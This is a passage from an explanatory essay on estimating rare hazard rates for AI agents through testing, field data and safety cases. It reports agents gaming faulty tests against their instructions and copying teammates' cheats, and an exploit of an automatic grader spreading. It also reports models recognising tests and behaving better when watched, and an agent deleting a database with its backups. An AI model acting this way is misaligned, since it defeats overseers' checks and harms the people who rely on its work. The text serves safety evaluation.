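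The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and that users don't adapt their requests to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. Going from a thousand tests to one day of deployment at a million runs a day already requires that factor, and going to a year requires a factor of 365,000.

Measuring the probabilities $p_i$ for an agent also takes many runs. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each means 100,000 runs, and a task with a deletion probability of 0.0001 would still nearly always show no deletions, which would leave its score undefined. The method would work better for an agent that fails often on a few tasks than for one that fails very rarely on every task.

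### What later work found

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentences with importance-sampling estimates of the probability of any harmful reply. They used a random 30% of 7,725 reworded harmful requests to predict the highest risk among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. But they extrapolated only from about 2,300 requests to 5,400, and with 25 rewordings of each original, nearly every original must have had rewordings in both groups. The result confirms that the approach works with better probabilities, and is only weak evidence that it would work over a thousandfold increase in scale.

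In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found a case where the method fails consistently. They took real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, the forecast from 250 test prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050 prompts.

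Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to the assumptions that the line stays straight beyond the test data and that the test includes any rare kinds of prompt with much higher risk than the others. Failure of the second assumption looks more serious for agents. If credential mismatches occur in one task in 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of containing none, while a million runs contain about a hundred. A line fitted to the other tasks can't be used to predict what the agent does after a mismatch.

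Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared error by a factor of 60 for a small language model guarding a password and by a factor of 14 for an agent in a grid world. They acknowledge that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer. For the database agent, it would be simpler to add more credential mismatches to the test and reweight the results, as in the earlier section on importance sampling.

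### When hazards cluster

All the database agents in a company may share a model, a set of instructions and a hosting provider, so a fault in any of these affects many runs at once. This doesn't change the expected number of hazards, but it makes the number vary much more. If any two runs on the same day have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the daily count is

$$np(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

With a million runs a day and $p = 0.00001$, even a correlation of $\rho = 0.00001$ between runs raises the standard deviation from 3.2 deletions a day to 10.5.

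Suppose, as an extreme case, that the provider serves a faulty configuration of the model on one day in a hundred. On those days the agent deletes production in 0.1% of runs, and on other days it never does. The average is still ten deletions a day, but the company sees none for months and then a thousand in one day. An analyst who ran a million tests on an ordinary day would report with 95% confidence that the probability of deletion is below 0.000003, less than a third of the true average. Spreading the same million tests evenly over a hundred different days would give a 63% chance of including a faulty day.

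Formulas for repeated trials often assume that the trials are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, for instance, calculates the chance that several attempts all succeed by treating them as independent draws from one distribution. This may be reasonable in a test laboratory that resets everything between runs, but it is much less reasonable for agents that read each other's work.

### Agents that copy each other

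*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents to measure how much one agent's behaviour can affect another's. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. They could instead submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

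Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of those that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The instructions mattered too. When they said that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone with an empty record cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record whose instructions left that sentence out.

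Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from the honest agents kept the share of cheaters at 12%.

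The experiments are strong evidence against treating agents in one system as independent, because they changed what agents saw while keeping the model the same. The size of the effect in other systems is less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and no agent cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and the experiments measured cheating on a test, which is very different from a hazardous action such as deleting a database.

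Two less controlled cases also suggest that agents do not misbehave independently. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems. After they had solved 37 correctly, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses misbehaviour that seems to have spread through a message board, but notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Some of the apparent spread could therefore be similar agents misbehaving for similar reasons, which would also violate independence.

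An analyst can deal with this by treating the whole system as the unit of sampling. Each run is one execution of the entire network, and the hazard is a deletion by any agent in it. Vaid's 12 networks would count as 12 runs, not 3,072, so testing would take far more computation. Testing one agent alone takes less, but for Vaid's teams it would have estimated the risk at 7% when the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to 94%.

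### Simulated tools

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct published comparison between predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour. The OpenAI researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a chosen user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then measured the same kinds in real traffic after the release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

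The predictions were typically within a factor of two. When a misbehaviour's frequency changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Still, for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, which mattered more than the mix of conversations. With a perfect environment, their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

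An agent's hazards depend on its tools, but testing an unreleased agent on a live database is unsafe, and copying every outside service is impractical. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model simulate the tools for about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. The simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. Another model tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these resources.

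Passing such a test shows that typical runs look realistic, but a deletion may depend on an unusual detail, such as a token that works on more systems than its label indicates. If the simulator always returned "permission denied" for that deletion, its runs would still look realistic, but they would no longer include the hazard.

### Models that recognise tests

Williams and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" made many of the tests recognizable.

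If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, the hazard rate measured in testing can be far below the rate in deployment. Suppose an agent recognises 99% of tests but also mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. It never deletes production when it thinks it is being tested, and deletes it with probability 0.001 when it doesn't. The measured rate would be 0.00001, while the rate in deployment would be 0.00095, which is 95 times higher.

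This example is probably too pessimistic, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it while working. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was facing an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. In simulated deployments, all measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use, which is a good reason to build tests from real tasks.

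### Attackers and updates

An attacker chooses the task mix, so the average hazard probability no longer applies. If the database agent's average is 0.00001 but one wording of a malicious request succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who finds that wording needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Such wordings may not be hard to find, since Angell and colleagues saw harmless-looking rewordings change the risk by orders of magnitude.

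Schwarzer and Niekum measured the effect of a similar mismatch in their password experiment. When they applied a forecast based on the mildest family of attacks to the other families, the squared error more than quadrupled. A company can therefore either limit its risk estimate to stated attacks, as SCARCE did, or look for the worst case.

The system also changes after the test. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, partly because of updates to the instructions and other adjustments. A test from March may therefore be out of date in May even if the model's name is the same. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems and found only 14 that mainly concern whether results stay valid over time.

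Littlewood and Strigini considered how far an old test record still applies after a bug fix, which is a much smaller update than a new language model. They argued that because a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, the old record supports the new version only if there is separate evidence that the fix introduced no new fault. They thought the only way to get such evidence was to run the new version for a long time without failure.

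### The limits of testing

Aviation authorities require that some computer systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check this by testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A system with a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour flight fails about once in $10^{10}$ hours. One copy on a test bench would take an average of 1.14 million years to fail once, and 10,000 copies tested together would take 114 years. A single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure probability.

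Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month in use, and testing each input takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 days. Agents benefit to some extent, because a company can run thousands of copies at once. But each test takes far longer than a tenth of a second, and running copies in parallel doesn't reduce the total cost. Showing that a hazard's probability is below $10^{-9}$ per run takes 3 billion runs without the hazard, or at least \$15 billion at Bhardwaj's prices.

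The same limit applies when testers find and fix faults along the way. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a command and control system, where the total testing time was 22 times the program's estimated mean time to failure after 40 failures and fixes, and 70 times after 130. Frequent faults appear first, so each later fix takes longer to find and improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

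Such results have influenced engineering standards. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that one can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

### Adding prior evidence and field data

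An analyst can use Bayes' rule to combine test results with other evidence, such as an inspection of the agent's permissions. Littlewood and Strigini accept that this helps, but judge that the reliability it can demonstrate falls well short of what aviation demands.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose that after inspecting the permissions, the analyst is 90% sure that the agent can't reach production at all. The other 10% covers the possibility of a mistake in the inspection. The agent then completes 30,000 clean runs. How much doubt remains depends on what the analyst believed would happen if the inspection was wrong:

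| If the inspection was wrong, the deletion probability is | Doubt after 30,000 clean runs |
|---|---|
| equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 | 0.0004% |
| 0.00001 | 7.6% |

In the first case, the tests would almost certainly have exposed a mistake. In the second, they would probably have missed it, so the doubt stays close to 10%. The test results are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from an assumption that the tests can't check. A cautious analyst should use the second row, which gives about a 7.6% chance of at least one deletion in the next million runs.

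Field data comes from real tasks, real tools and real users, and the company would pay for those runs anyway. A week without a deletion at a million runs a day bounds the probability of a deletion below 0.0000005 per run, if the model and its instructions didn't change and the company would have noticed a deletion. This evidence is weaker if hazards cluster, because the fault that causes them may not have occurred that week.

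Customers bear the risk while the evidence accumulates, but a gradual release limits it. After 30,000 clean tests, the company could give the agent 10,000 real tasks a day. At the upper bound on the deletion probability, that means one expected deletion a day. Thirty clean days would lower the bound to about 0.00001, and the company could then increase the volume.

### Using the number in a safety case

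A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Littlewood and Strigini describe how such arguments set targets for software based on the risk the larger system is allowed to pose. The aviation figure of $10^{-9}$ per hour, for example, amounts to about a 10% chance of one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

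For the database agent, the company might accept one permanent loss of production records a year. With 365 million runs a year, that requires a probability below $2.7 \times 10^{-9}$ per run, which testing the agent can't establish. But a permanent loss also requires the other protections to fail:

| Protections in the safety case | Permitted rate of attempted deletions | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
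| None | $2.7 \times 10^{-9}$ | 1.1 billion |
| Backups restore 99.9% of deletions | $2.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1.1 million |
| Backups, and a permission check that blocks 99% of attempts | $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | 11,000 |

The last row requires a feasible amount of testing. It takes about 3,000 test restores of the backups and about 300 attempts that the permission check should block, with no failures in either set. Each of the three bounds holds with 95% confidence, so all three hold together with at least 85% confidence.

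The multiplication is valid only if 99.9% is the success rate of the backups after deletions that got past the permission check. The PocketOS agent deleted the database and its backups with a single call, so the two protections failed together. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to running several separately written programs in parallel, because experiments can't show that such programs fail independently at the rates that matter. Using a second language model as the permission check would risk the same problem, because it may misread the same table name in the same way. The argument is stronger if the backups are in an account that the agent has no credentials for.

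The company can also check this safety case much sooner than a claim about permanent losses. At the highest permitted rate, the permission check would log about 270 attempted deletions a day. If it logs 1,000 in a day, the company knows that its test estimate no longer holds and can stop the agent.
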